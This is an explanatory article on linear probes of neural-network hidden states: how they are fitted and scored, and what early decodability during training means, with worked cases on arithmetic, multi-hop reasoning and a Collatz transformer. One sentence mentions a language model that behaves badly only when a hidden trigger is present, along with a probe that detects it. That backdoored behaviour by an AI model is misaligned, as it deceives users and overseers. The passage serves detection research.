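# Linear probes of intermediate computations in neural networks, and what it means when a feature is decodable before outputs improve

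## What a linear probe is and how one is trained

A linear probe is a small statistical model, usually a logistic or ridge regression, that researchers fit to the intermediate values a neural network computes to test whether those values predict some quantity. The quantity might be whether an input integer is odd, how many brackets are open at a given point in a string, or the carry in a sum. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared the classifiers to thermometers, because each takes a measurement at one place without changing the network. Language researchers were fitting similar classifiers at about the same time, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying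 the internals of networks.

Probes have become important to the study of training because, early in training, they can often predict some step of the correct method almost perfectly while the network's own answers are still mostly wrong. The answers may take tens of thousands more training steps to improve to the same degree. Some researchers think the network has already learned the useful structure and the part that produces the outputs lags behind. Others think the structure is still forming slowly and the probe has detected only part of it. A more sceptical view is that a high probe score may be weak evidence of learning in the first place.

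### Layers, positions and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), combines its entries using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new vector on. The network's vector at a given layer for a given input is called its hidden state, and the vector's entries are called hidden activations. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps, which lets researchers later examine the network as it was at that point in training.

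Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, digits, brackets) and keeps a separate hidden state at the position of each token. This running hidden state is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, the state after layer ℓ is

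h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions, MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and h′_ℓ is the state after attention has made its addition. The residual stream is therefore a running sum. Whatever layer 2 writes is still in the sum at layer 6 unless some later layer cancels it. To say where a probe sits in a transformer, one has to give both a layer and a position.

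Researchers can save the wrong vector because software for different architectures returns different vectors under similar names (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). In Mamba, a sequence model that is not a transformer, each block returns its own output and the earlier running sum separately. A researcher who saves only the sum leaves out the current block's output, and the saved vector differs from the true one by 31% in relative size in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

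### The recipe

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026) describes a typical case in full. The network is a transformer that learns one step of the Collatz map, which sends an even integer n to n/2 and an odd one to 3n + 1. Its encoder reads the digits of n, written in base 8, and its decoder writes the digits of the result. The rule that applies depends on whether n is even, so parity is a natural intermediate quantity, meaning a value that an algorithm for the task computes on the way to the answer.

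The researcher first defines the quantity exactly, because the labels must come from a source other than the network. For parity, the label is n mod 2, which a line of code can compute for any number of inputs. Gomezjurado also labelled the inputs with the next three binary digits of n, to test whether the encoder contained finer information about n than its parity.

Then the researcher freezes the network's weights at their checkpoint values, so no error signal from the probe reaches them. Alain and Bengio made this a condition of the method. If the probe's errors could alter the weights, training would push the network to make the quantity readable, and the probe would be measuring its own effect on the network.

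The experimenter then runs the labelled inputs through the frozen network and records the hidden states at the chosen layer and position. Gomezjurado instead averaged the final-layer encoder states over all positions. This gives one vector per input regardless of how many digits the input has, but it dilutes a quantity that sits at a single position, and a good score no longer shows where that quantity was. Storing the vectors saves time. With one large image network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second, compared with about 6,000 a second when they read saved activations from disk. In another network, the early layers produced a few million numbers per image, and they kept a random 1,000 for each probe, partly to save storage and partly because a probe with too many inputs can fit almost any set of labels.

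Many researchers then standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the data and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty described below discourages large weights. However, Jiang notes that converting the fitted weights back to the original coordinates means dividing them by the same standard deviations, which inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary. For a pretrained Mamba model on a parity task, the resulting direction carried no more of the activations' variation than a random direction did. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to delete the direction and observe the effect, though it doesn't harm the probe's score.

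Now comes the fit. For a quantity with two values the usual probe is a logistic regression,

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where h is the recorded vector, w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the label a is 1 (here, that n is odd). Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

−Σ [a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

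The sum runs over the fitting examples and grows when the probe gives the true label a low probability. The last term is the L2 penalty, the squared length of w times a constant λ, which discourages large weights that happen to suit a few examples. Suppose the hidden state had only two coordinates, h = (1, 0.5), and the fit gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. Then w·h + b = 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so the probe predicts "odd". The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe only measures how far along that direction a given state lies. With more than two classes, a matrix replaces w and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In either form the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio remark, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

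Finally, the researcher tests the probe on inputs left out of the fit. Gomezjurado took 5,000 integers that the network had not trained on, fitted the probe to 80% of them and scored it on the remaining 20%. Testing on held-out inputs guards against memorised labels, but it does not show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the network's representations. Many studies therefore add a control task with arbitrary labels.

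For a numerical target the standard choice is ridge regression, which predicts ŷ = w·h + b and minimises

Σ (y − ŷ)² + α‖w‖²

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used this form with α = 1 and without standardising in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Their networks learned strings of balanced brackets, and the probe's target was depth, the number of brackets still open after each character. In the string ([{}]) the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

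### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It is hard to interpret without the label frequencies, because a probe that always gives the most common answer can score well. Jiang had this problem with bracket counts in Python code, where only 7 of 16 possible values occurred in a sample of 2,000 chunks. Plain accuracy differed by as much as 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

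AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly picked positive example gets a higher score than a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. It is often used when a probe serves as an alarm. Barez and colleagues cite a linear detector with an AUROC above 0.99 for a language model that behaves badly only when a hidden trigger is present.

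For numerical targets the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean goes below zero. The depth probe of Sharma and colleagues reached an R² of 0.44 on strings like those it was fitted on. On much deeper strings it fell to −1.00. Yet the correlation between predicted and true depth was still 0.38 on those deeper strings, because the probe kept some of the ordering while getting the absolute level wrong (the mean depth had risen from about 1 to about 5). Whether depth was "decodable" there depends on which of the two numbers one reports. Hence a stricter use of the word, in which a quantity is decodable only if a linear probe predicts it on held-out inputs better than stated baselines allow.

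### Why the probe is linear

A linear probe is a weak tool compared with the deep nonlinear networks it is used to study, but it can test whether a layer holds information in a convenient form. Alain and Bengio point out that processing cannot add information about the input, so any information about a picture that is present in a later layer was already present in the pixels. Their example is a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains everything in the photograph but in a form that people can't readily use to recognize the lion. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, their probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

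The transformer architecture gives another reason to use linear probes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) observes that a transformer passes information through linear maps at crucial points. An attention head multiplies the states it copies by matrices, and the last step from hidden state to output scores multiplies by another matrix. These components could in principle extract anything a linear probe can, whereas a more powerful probe might compute the quantity itself from information that the network never combined. The paper's theorem covers only features that are linearly decodable by definition, so it doesn't establish how often networks store features that way.

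A failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent, because networks often encode information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 but replaced the final matrix with a nonlinear module. The network solved about 95% of unseen problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states solved about 20%. The hidden states therefore contained the information in a form that the nonlinear module could use and the probe could not. In some repeat runs the network learned a more regular, circular code, and only in those runs did the linear probe also succeed.

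A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong quantity to predict. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored 62–75%, but the score rose to 99% when the labels became "my piece" and "your piece", relative to the player to move. The two labellings carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but black-or-white flips relative to mine-or-yours on every move, and no single direction can capture a flip that depends on a second variable. The form of the target also matters. The survey lists language models that store the days of the week around a circle. A ridge regression that predicts the day as a number from 0 to 6 will have trouble near the ends of that range, because days 6 and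 0 are neighbours on the circle, whereas a seven-way linear classifier can separate all seven points. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A claim about a network during training must also state the checkpoint.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher who follows a network through training can fit a new probe at every checkpoint, as Gomezjurado did, or fit a probe at one checkpoint and apply the same w and b at all the others. Refitting tests whether any direction predicts the quantity at a given checkpoint, while reusing the probe tests whether one particular direction does.

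Frozen and refitted probes can give widely different results. In an example from Jiang, hidden states carry a binary quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe uses only the first coordinate. If that coordinate goes to zero, the frozen probe becomes useless, but a refitted one reads y from the second coordinate with no loss of accuracy. Real networks behave much like this. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction from a network trained on brackets, a new probe scored 1.000, the same as the original. Training can have a similar effect without any deletion, by gradually moving a quantity from one direction to another. The frozen probe's accuracy then falls even though the quantity is still decodable. A curve made with a probe from the end of training will also tend to rise later than a curve of refitted probes, because it can't rise until the final direction appears. A finding that a feature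 became decodable at step 2,000 can therefore depend on which kind of probe was used.

Frozen probes are useful in experiments that alter the activations. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes probes for the contents of a bracket stack in Pythia-1B, an open language model. The probes were fitted on 128 strings at one late checkpoint, then kept fixed through a series of interventions and scored on three separate batches of 128 strings. Because the probes did not change, any fall in the score came from the altered activations. Refitted probes might have adapted to the altered activations and hidden the effect.

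### Two senses of "before"

"Decodable before the output is right" can refer to two timescales. One is the course of a single computation. A network runs its layers in order, and a language model also processes tokens in order, so a probe may find a quantity at layer 10 of 30, or several words before it affects the text. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses probes this way, on a trained model, at the same position the output is read from but possibly at an earlier layer. A network that answers correctly has to compute the intermediate steps before the result, so finding an intermediate quantity at an earlier layer is expected.

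The other timescale is training, where "before" means at an earlier checkpoint, when the weights were different and the network was worse at the task. The puzzle about early decodability concerns this sense, because the quantity is readable in a network that does not yet give the right answers. The order of the layers still matters, because a quantity readable in the middle of the network at an early checkpoint may not reach the last layer at that checkpoint. Alain and Bengio covered both senses in one image network by plotting probe errors across the layers at four points during two weeks of training.

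### Grokking and the three curves

The delay is most dramatic in grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen inputs abruptly, long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 for small transformers learning modular arithmetic. In a typical version, the network learns to compute (a + b) mod 113 from some of the possible pairs. It soon gets nearly all the training pairs right but does little better than guessing on the held-out pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs climbs quickly to near 100%. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) dates this change by applying a rolling window to held-out accuracy. It also measures the hidden states and the network's answers on non-overlapping sets of held-out pairs.

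Arguments about the delay rely on three curves plotted against training steps: the probe's accuracy, the accuracy of the network's own output, and the difference between them, called the probe-output gap. In Gomezjurado's Collatz network, the parity probe had reached 99.7% accuracy by step 2,000, when the network wrote the full answer correctly for 38% of inputs. The big jump in output accuracy came around step 44,000. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a guess at parity is right half the time and a guess at a whole string of digits is almost never right. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Two Speeds of Learning* by having the probe predict the answer itself. They call the network's last matrix the readout and everything before it the encoder, then compare the actual readout with the best regularised linear readout they can fit to the same hidden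 states. In the Collatz study, "readout" means the entire decoder. A gap doesn't always appear. In the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues, the depth probe's accuracy and the task accuracy had both levelled off by step 5,000.

The third curve shows how much output accuracy drops after an intervention, meaning a change to activations or weights, that targets what the probe has found. Gomezjurado rescaled the probe's weights to a direction u of length 1, replaced each encoder state h with h − (h·u)u, which removes the component along u, and ran the decoder on the result. Output accuracy dropped by at most 8.2 percentage points, at step 18,000, and by only 0.3 points at step 22,000, though the parity probe had been near its ceiling since step 2,000. Gomezjurado places this largest drop just before the network groks, which is hard to reconcile with a jump near step 44,000 and suggests that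 the curves come from different runs.

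## Finding the steps of an algorithm inside trained networks

Parity is a single fact about an input, but most algorithms have several steps, and a researcher can work out the value at each step and fit a probe to it. Column addition is the usual example. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, writes it as three formulas. Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Let a_i and b_i be the two input digits in column i, and let c_i be the carry that enters the column, with c_0 = 0. Then

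r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i

y_i = r_i mod 10

c_(i+1) = ⌊r_i / 10⌋

Here r_i is the column's total, y_i is the digit to write down, and the last line rounds down to give the carry for the next column. In 47 + 38, the units column totals 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens column totals 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 0. A probe for the digit needs ten classes, and a probe for the carry needs two.

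### Baselines for the carry

A probe can predict the carry with 55% accuracy by always answering 0, without using any information about the digits, because only 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add up to 10 or more.

Now suppose the hidden state contains the units digit of the result and nothing else about the sum. A result that ends in 9 never comes with a carry, because two digits add up to at most 18. A result that ends in 0 comes with one in nine cases out of ten, the exception being 0 + 0. In general, y + 1 pairs give the result digit y without a carry and 9 − y pairs give it with one. The best rule is to answer 1 when y is 4 or less and 0 otherwise, and this is right for 75 of the 100 pairs. (It fails on 47 + 38, since six pairs of digits add up to 5 and only four to 15.)

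One input digit is just as useful. If the probe can read the 7 in 47 but not the 8 in 38, the chance of a carry is 7 in 10, and guessing the more likely outcome for each digit again gets 75 of the 100 pairs right. A carry probe with 75% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the carry separately. Using equal numbers of carry and no-carry examples lowers the accuracy of always guessing "no carry" to 50%, but the rule based on the result digit still scores about 75%.

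### Choosing the targets

Choosing probe targets also means assuming a particular algorithm. A network that computed 47 + 38 as 47 + 40 − 2, which involves no carry, could give the right answer and fail every carry probe. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, built test functions from known small steps and fitted ridge probes for every intermediate value at every layer. They wrote the functions themselves but used those steps only as a reference, because different sets of steps can compute the same function.

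If a network makes mistakes, probing it requires separate labels for the correct value and the value it writes. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, an open language model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. At the last layer, for a digit in the middle of the answer, their logistic probes recovered the column sum modulo 10, excluding the incoming carry, with 98.6% accuracy, and the incoming carry with 96.8%. The probe for the digit the model went on to write scored 98.8%, and the probe for the correct digit scored 94.9%. Each target had its own balanced dataset, so small differences between these scores mean little.

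They also probed for a value that the schoolbook method doesn't use, the total of all the columns to the right, in units of the current column. If the next two columns have sums of 14 and 11, the value is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is its whole part, 1. The model's off-by-one errors were concentrated where this value was close to a whole number, so that a slight misestimate would change the carry. The carry label alone could not have shown this pattern, because it is 1 for both 1.02 and 1.51.

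### Addition layer by layer

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, probed for several of these quantities across the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which got 97% of sums with one to six digits right. The prompt was "Calculate: num1 + num2 = ", and the probes read the state at its final space, where the model has to produce the start of the answer. To test for carries, Yan made a set of 1,000 three-digit sums for each of the three columns, with a carry in half of the sums. The accuracy of the carry probes started to rise at about layer 14 and was near 100% by layer 19 for all three columns. That is far above 75%, so the probes could not have reached it using only the result digit or only one input digit. They could have reached it if the state held both input digits in a suitable form, since a linear probe can add two numbers and compare the total with 10.

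Yan also fitted probes for the sum. Their accuracy was near chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19. Probes for the individual digits of the sum became reliably accurate only after about layer 28. Yan then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers. In 1,000 test sums, the correct token first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31.

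Yan describes four stages: the model recognises the type of formula, computes carries and sums, represents the digits of the result, and prepares the output. The data show a clear gap between the carry and sum probes and the logit lens, but the order of the middle stages is less certain. The carries and the sum became decodable at about the same layers, so the probes don't show that the carries came first, as column addition would require. The sum probe's task was also easier than its name suggests, because its ten classes were consecutive sums such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit. Oddly, the probe for the units digit itself did well only at much later layers. The datasets may explain this difference. The sum probes had 400 examples per class within one narrow range, while the digit probes had 1,000 problems spread over the three-digit sums. The digit stage may therefore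 appear later partly because the digits were harder to probe.

In Qwen3-4B the change was more abrupt. Wen and colleagues fitted small nonlinear probes at every layer. Their accuracy on the column sum, the correct digit and the written digit stayed near chance until layer 24 of 36, where all three became readable together. Accuracy on the incoming carry was more erratic before layer 24. In a separate comparison, linear probes decoded the digits with over 90% accuracy in layers 24 to 29, while the logit lens still did poorly. In both models, a probe can recover the result several layers before the output matrix can turn it into the right token.

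### What a curve by layer can localise

When probe accuracy goes from chance at one layer to over 90% at the next, the later layer has made the quantity linearly readable at the probed position. It may have computed the quantity there, or its attention module may have copied it from another position where earlier layers had already computed it. Wen and colleagues probed the two modules separately and found the sharpest gains in the output of attention, which is compatible with either explanation.

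The curve is less informative after the jump. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a quantity tends to remain readable whether or not any later layer uses it. Some studies therefore summarise the curve by where it rises. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) records the first layer at which accuracy reaches 60% and the share of layers at or above that level. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) plots the change in accuracy from each layer to the next. Accuracy can also fall. Yan's probe for the carry in the hundreds column peaked around layer 19 or 20 and then got noticeably worse, perhaps because later layers added information that obscured the carry.

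Dalton found a flat curve, with no such jump, for Olmo-3-7B on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Olmo-3-7B is an open model with released checkpoints from several stages of training. At the last token of the prompt, the probe for the incoming carry averaged 71% accuracy at one checkpoint and 74% at another, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common label. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 78% at every layer. The result digit was not decodable, with 23% accuracy against a 25% baseline.

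These scores do not show where the model computes the carry, or even that it does so at this position. A probe that could read only one input digit would score roughly in the low seventies, though the 75% figure for that case is only a guide because Dalton's sums were not purely random. The probes were also trained on very few problems, at most 192 for one checkpoint and 125 for the other, so more data might have revealed a rise that does not appear in these curves. Dalton also moved the hidden state along the probe's carry direction, and this affected the answer no more than moving it in random directions. Dalton concludes only that some information about the carry is decodable.

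Curves can also be flat because the scores are already near the maximum. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a median probe accuracy of 0.998 or higher at trained checkpoints of a language model, with most of its 164 concepts at 0.99 or above. Scores this close together are no basis for ranking the model's 24 layers. If the curve is flat at chance, the researcher may have probed the wrong token. In the multiplication network of *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a space precedes each digit of the answer, and the network encodes the incoming carry at that space. A probe at the end of the prompt could easily miss it.

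### Following a chain of steps

A layer curve has more to show when a computation has a longer chain of steps, because each step needs the result of the one before. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small transformers to follow links around a cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. If the links run from 3 to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9, then four hops from node 3 lead to node 9, and the intermediate nodes are 11, 6 and 2. Training never rewarded the transformers for producing these intermediate nodes.

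The study compared an ordinary 32-layer transformer with a looped one, which runs the same four layers eight times and has about an eighth of the parameters. After every layer, the probes read the state just before the answer. Sesodia and colleagues fitted the probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. They counted a node as decodable once its selectivity, the probe's accuracy minus that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, reached 0.5. The same kind of probe on an untrained looped network stayed within 0.008 of chance. The table gives the first layer at which each node was decodable in three networks trained at the same learning rate, all of which answered at least 98% of four-hop questions correctly.

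| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers run 8 times | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary, 32 layers, first run | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, 32 layers, another run | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

The nodes become decodable gradually in the looped network, but only in the last few layers of the ordinary network. In the last row, the third node becomes decodable one layer after the answer that supposedly depends on it. This could be an effect of the 0.5 threshold, or the network may compute the answer without using a linearly decodable third node.

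Sesodia and colleagues also used probes to decide between two algorithms. On a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as 4 hops backward, so a network could compute the answer by the shorter backward route. In a looped network with two layers run 16 times, the nodes on the forward route reached selectivities of 0.92 to 0.96, while the three intermediate nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29. This is fairly strong evidence that the network follows the forward route, and it is more convincing than a high score for one algorithm's steps alone.

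But a network from another training run of the same design answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although nodes 2 to 7 never became decodable. It may have stored them in a nonlinear form or at other positions, or used some other method, and the probes cannot distinguish these possibilities.

A node can also remain decodable after the walk has moved past it, on average for about two more passes through the loop. To test what the states do, Sesodia and colleagues copied them at the answer position from one prompt into a second prompt with the same cycle but a different start node. In two of three runs, copying after the second pass made the network give the first prompt's answer every time. In the third run, this happened after the sixth pass. They then copied states between prompts with different cycles. If the copied state held only the current node, the network should have continued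 from that node along the second prompt's cycle. Only one run in five did this more often than chance, and then in at most 19% of cases, so the copied states evidently carried more than the node the probe had read.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, followed a chain across positions as well as layers. They used CODI, a training method in which a network learns to replace written reasoning with a few hidden vectors, here six, that it produces one after another before it answers. The task starts from s_1 = x_1 and then applies

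s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 · 9 + 1 = 55, which is 5 modulo 50, and the second gives 5 · 4 + 1 = 21. The 5 is the bridge value, the only intermediate result in this two-step version. The probes chose among 50 classes, so chance accuracy was 2%. Liang and Pan fitted and tested them only on problems that the network, a three-layer transformer, had solved, so the scores don't cover problems it got wrong.

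Probes decoded the bridge value almost perfectly at all six latent steps. They largely failed to decode the last input at those steps, but a probe decoded it with about 85% accuracy at the position that produces the answer. This is consistent with a network that computes the bridge value first and combines it with the last input at the end.

The probe scored high at all six latent steps, so its scores can't be used to tell which steps affect the answer. Liang and Pan therefore replaced the state at one step with the state from a second problem that had the same last input but a different bridge value. This changed the answer to that of the second problem in 80% of cases at the first latent step, 72% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and none at the sixth, where the probe could still read the bridge value. The model could still make some use of the late copies, though. When the researchers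 blocked the answer position from reading the other latent steps and the markers around them, the sixth step alone was enough for 28% of the correct answers, and the third step alone for 94%. Replacing a late copy probably has no effect because the earlier ones are enough.

With four or more steps of calculation, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably decodable. The network may not have needed to compute the earlier ones, because some steps discard information about them. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 maps ten different values to each possible result, preserving only the original value's remainder on division by 5. A network can therefore often find the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of what came earlier. Liang and Pan tested this explanation with the modulus 41. Because 41 is prime, no step discards information, so this shortcut is not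 available. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer decodable.

### Before or during the written reasoning

Ordinary language models can write out their steps as text, called a chain of thought (CoT). The model might settle on the answer before it starts writing or derive it along the way. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, examined which happens using puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They fitted a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 puzzles. The 2,000 test puzzles shared no equation with the training set, so a probe could not just memorise that 2 + 3 makes 5. They counted a value as derived at the first position where the probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate.

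For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe anywhere in the prompt decoded B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Once the model was writing its reasoning, probes decoded both values with over 97% accuracy. The timing of this rise is better evidence of when the model computes the values than the 97% figure, because after the model writes "B = 5", a probe can read the 5 from the text. Accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared, so the model seems to work out each value just before writing it.

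Eight other models behaved similarly, with prompt scores for A between 17.8% and 26.0%. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%, which strongly suggests that their probes always gave the most common digit. The scores for B ranged from 29% to 67%, so some models may have done part of the first calculation early. In puzzles with an equation that the answer didn't require, such as C = 4 + 5, the probe for C in Qwen2.5-7B never scored above 44%. Kudo and colleagues also replaced blocks of hidden states with states from other puzzles. Replacing those in the written reasoning often changed Qwen2.5-7B's final answer, while replacing those in the prompt had little effect. They conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how the models reach their answers. The evidence supports this for short puzzles in which worked examples showed the models exactly which steps to write.

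Differences between the prompts probably explain most of the gap between these results and Yan's. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Yan could decode the result of a three-digit addition almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, whereas in the closely related Llama3.1-8B, the value of B, a one-digit sum, reached only 29.6% before the model began writing. The next token after Yan's prompt has to be the start of the answer, so the sum must be ready. After the prompt used by Kudo and colleagues, the model first copies the first equation, so it can do the arithmetic later. A low probe score at the end of a prompt can therefore mean that the value isn't needed yet, even if the model could easily compute it.

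## The view that structure is learned early and the output stage lags

When a probe reaches its maximum accuracy long before a network's answers improve, the simplest explanation is that the network has already organised the information but has not yet learned to use it. On this view, the hidden states at an early checkpoint contain what the task requires, and most of the remaining training goes into the output stage, which turns hidden states into outputs. A researcher could test this by keeping the early hidden states fixed and training only the output stage. If the view is correct, the network should learn to solve the task.

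Gomezjurado's Collatz study is the fullest case for this view. Its network has a separate encoder and decoder, so a researcher can freeze or replace either one and see how this affects the delay.

### The two branches of the Collatz step

The encoder's six layers read the digits of an integer n between 1 and 10,000. The decoder's six layers write the digits of the next Collatz value, most significant digit first, using information about n that cross-attention copies from the encoder's states.

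Halving an even number is fairly easy. Let d_i be digit i of n in base b, counted from the right and starting at 0. In an even base, digit i of n/2 is

e_i = ⌊d_i / 2⌋ + (d_(i+1) mod 2) · b/2

so each output digit depends on only two neighbouring input digits. The number 12 is 14 in base 8, and the formula gives ⌊4/2⌋ + 1 · 4 = 6.

An odd number needs 3n + 1, which involves carries. The first carry is c_0 = 1, the output digit is (3d_i + c_i) mod b, and the next carry is

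c_(i+1) = ⌊(3d_i + c_i) / b⌋

The number 13 is 15 in base 8. Its last digit gives 3 · 5 + 1 = 16, so the output digit is 0 and the carry is 2. The next digit gives 3 · 1 + 2 = 5, and the answer is 50, which is 40 in decimal. Carries move from right to left, but the decoder writes from left to right, so the first digit it writes may depend on a carry that starts at the last digit.

By step 2,000, probes could decode parity almost perfectly at all six encoder layers, but the network got every digit right in only 38% of its answers. The big jump in accuracy came around step 44,000. Gomezjurado concludes that the encoder learned the structure early and that the decoder took tens of thousands of steps to learn to use it.

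Half of the integers are even, so a network that halved every even number correctly and failed on every odd one would score 50%, more than the 38% this network scored. The even branch improved before the odd branch, so a large part of what the network still had to learn was multiplication by 3. Parity determines which branch applies but does not help with the carries. Parity is also easy for the encoder to represent in base 8, where the last digit alone determines it.

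The probes for n modulo 4, 8 and 16 are more informative. The remainder modulo 16 includes the parity of the second-to-last digit, which the halving formula uses. In Gomezjurado's main results, all of these probes approach their ceiling by about step 2,000, but a breakdown in the appendix shows the modulo-16 probe starting at 67.6% and rising slowly.

### Replacing the encoder or the decoder

To find out which half of the network causes the delay, Gomezjurado trained a network until its accuracy converged and then reused its parts. In an encoder transplant, the converged encoder stays frozen while a new decoder learns from scratch. A decoder transplant does the reverse. A decoder rewind also uses the converged encoder, but the decoder starts from the weights it had at step 2,000.

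| Condition | Encoder | Decoder | Accuracy on held-out integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | new | new | 70% at step 66,000; 86.1% at the end |
| Encoder transplant | converged, frozen | new | 70% at step 24,000; 92.4% at the end |
| Decoder transplant | new | converged, frozen | drifts downward |
| Decoder rewind | converged, frozen | from step 2,000 | 91.9% by step 22,000; 97.6% at the end |

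The rewound decoder improved immediately on both branches, without the long plateau. Gomezjurado reasons that the main delay in joint training must be in the decoder, since the decoder learns quickly once the encoder is fixed.

This doesn't seem to follow. A new decoder has everything to learn, however good its encoder is, so if learning to decode were the slow part, the transplanted network should have been slow too. Instead, transplanting a trained encoder removed most of the delay, as one would expect if the encoder were the main bottleneck. Gomezjurado states this expectation just before giving the result.

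The decoder transplant is weak evidence about which half of the network is slow in ordinary training. The finished decoder did not help at all, which seems to suggest that the encoder is the slow half. But a frozen decoder can use only hidden states arranged as they were in its original network. A new encoder has to reproduce that arrangement, which is a stricter requirement than solving the task in any way it can.

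Gomezjurado calls a third possibility coupled dynamics. In joint training, the decoder has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing. Freezing the encoder makes the decoder's input both stable and better, so the rewind cannot show which change helped.

The gains in final accuracy also vary between runs. On one random seed (which fixes the initial weights and other random choices), training from scratch reached 94.4%, while the encoder transplant ended at 54.4% and the rewind at 62.0%. This suggests that a converged encoder doesn't always contain what a decoder needs in a form that is quick to learn. In another set of runs, five new decoders on a converged encoder averaged 97.8%, and the worst reached 95.9%. But joint training reached 96.9% there, so the new decoders' average advantage shrank from 11.5 points to less than one.

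Gomezjurado's largest replication used six seeds and a harder case. New base-2 models given a frozen encoder from a base-24 network averaged 75.1% after 300,000 steps, compared with 36.5% for base-2 networks trained from scratch. On odd integers, the averages were 52.4% and 11.9%. A good encoder helps a lot here, which fits a lagging decoder but fits at least as well with base-2 networks having trouble forming a good encoder.

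### Was the early encoder good enough?

All of these interventions used an encoder from the end of training, but the claim is about the encoder at step 2,000. A probe can decode parity from both, but they may not be equally useful. The encoder had many thousands of steps to change after step 2,000, and the probe's accuracy was already at its ceiling, so it could not have reflected any improvement.

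A direct test would freeze the encoder from step 2,000 and train a new decoder on it for the full budget. If the decoder soon reached about 97%, the encoder was already sufficient at step 2,000. If the decoder levelled off well below that, the encoder still lacked something. If the decoder reached 97% only after a long plateau, that would be the clearest evidence for a lagging decoder, because the encoder was frozen throughout.

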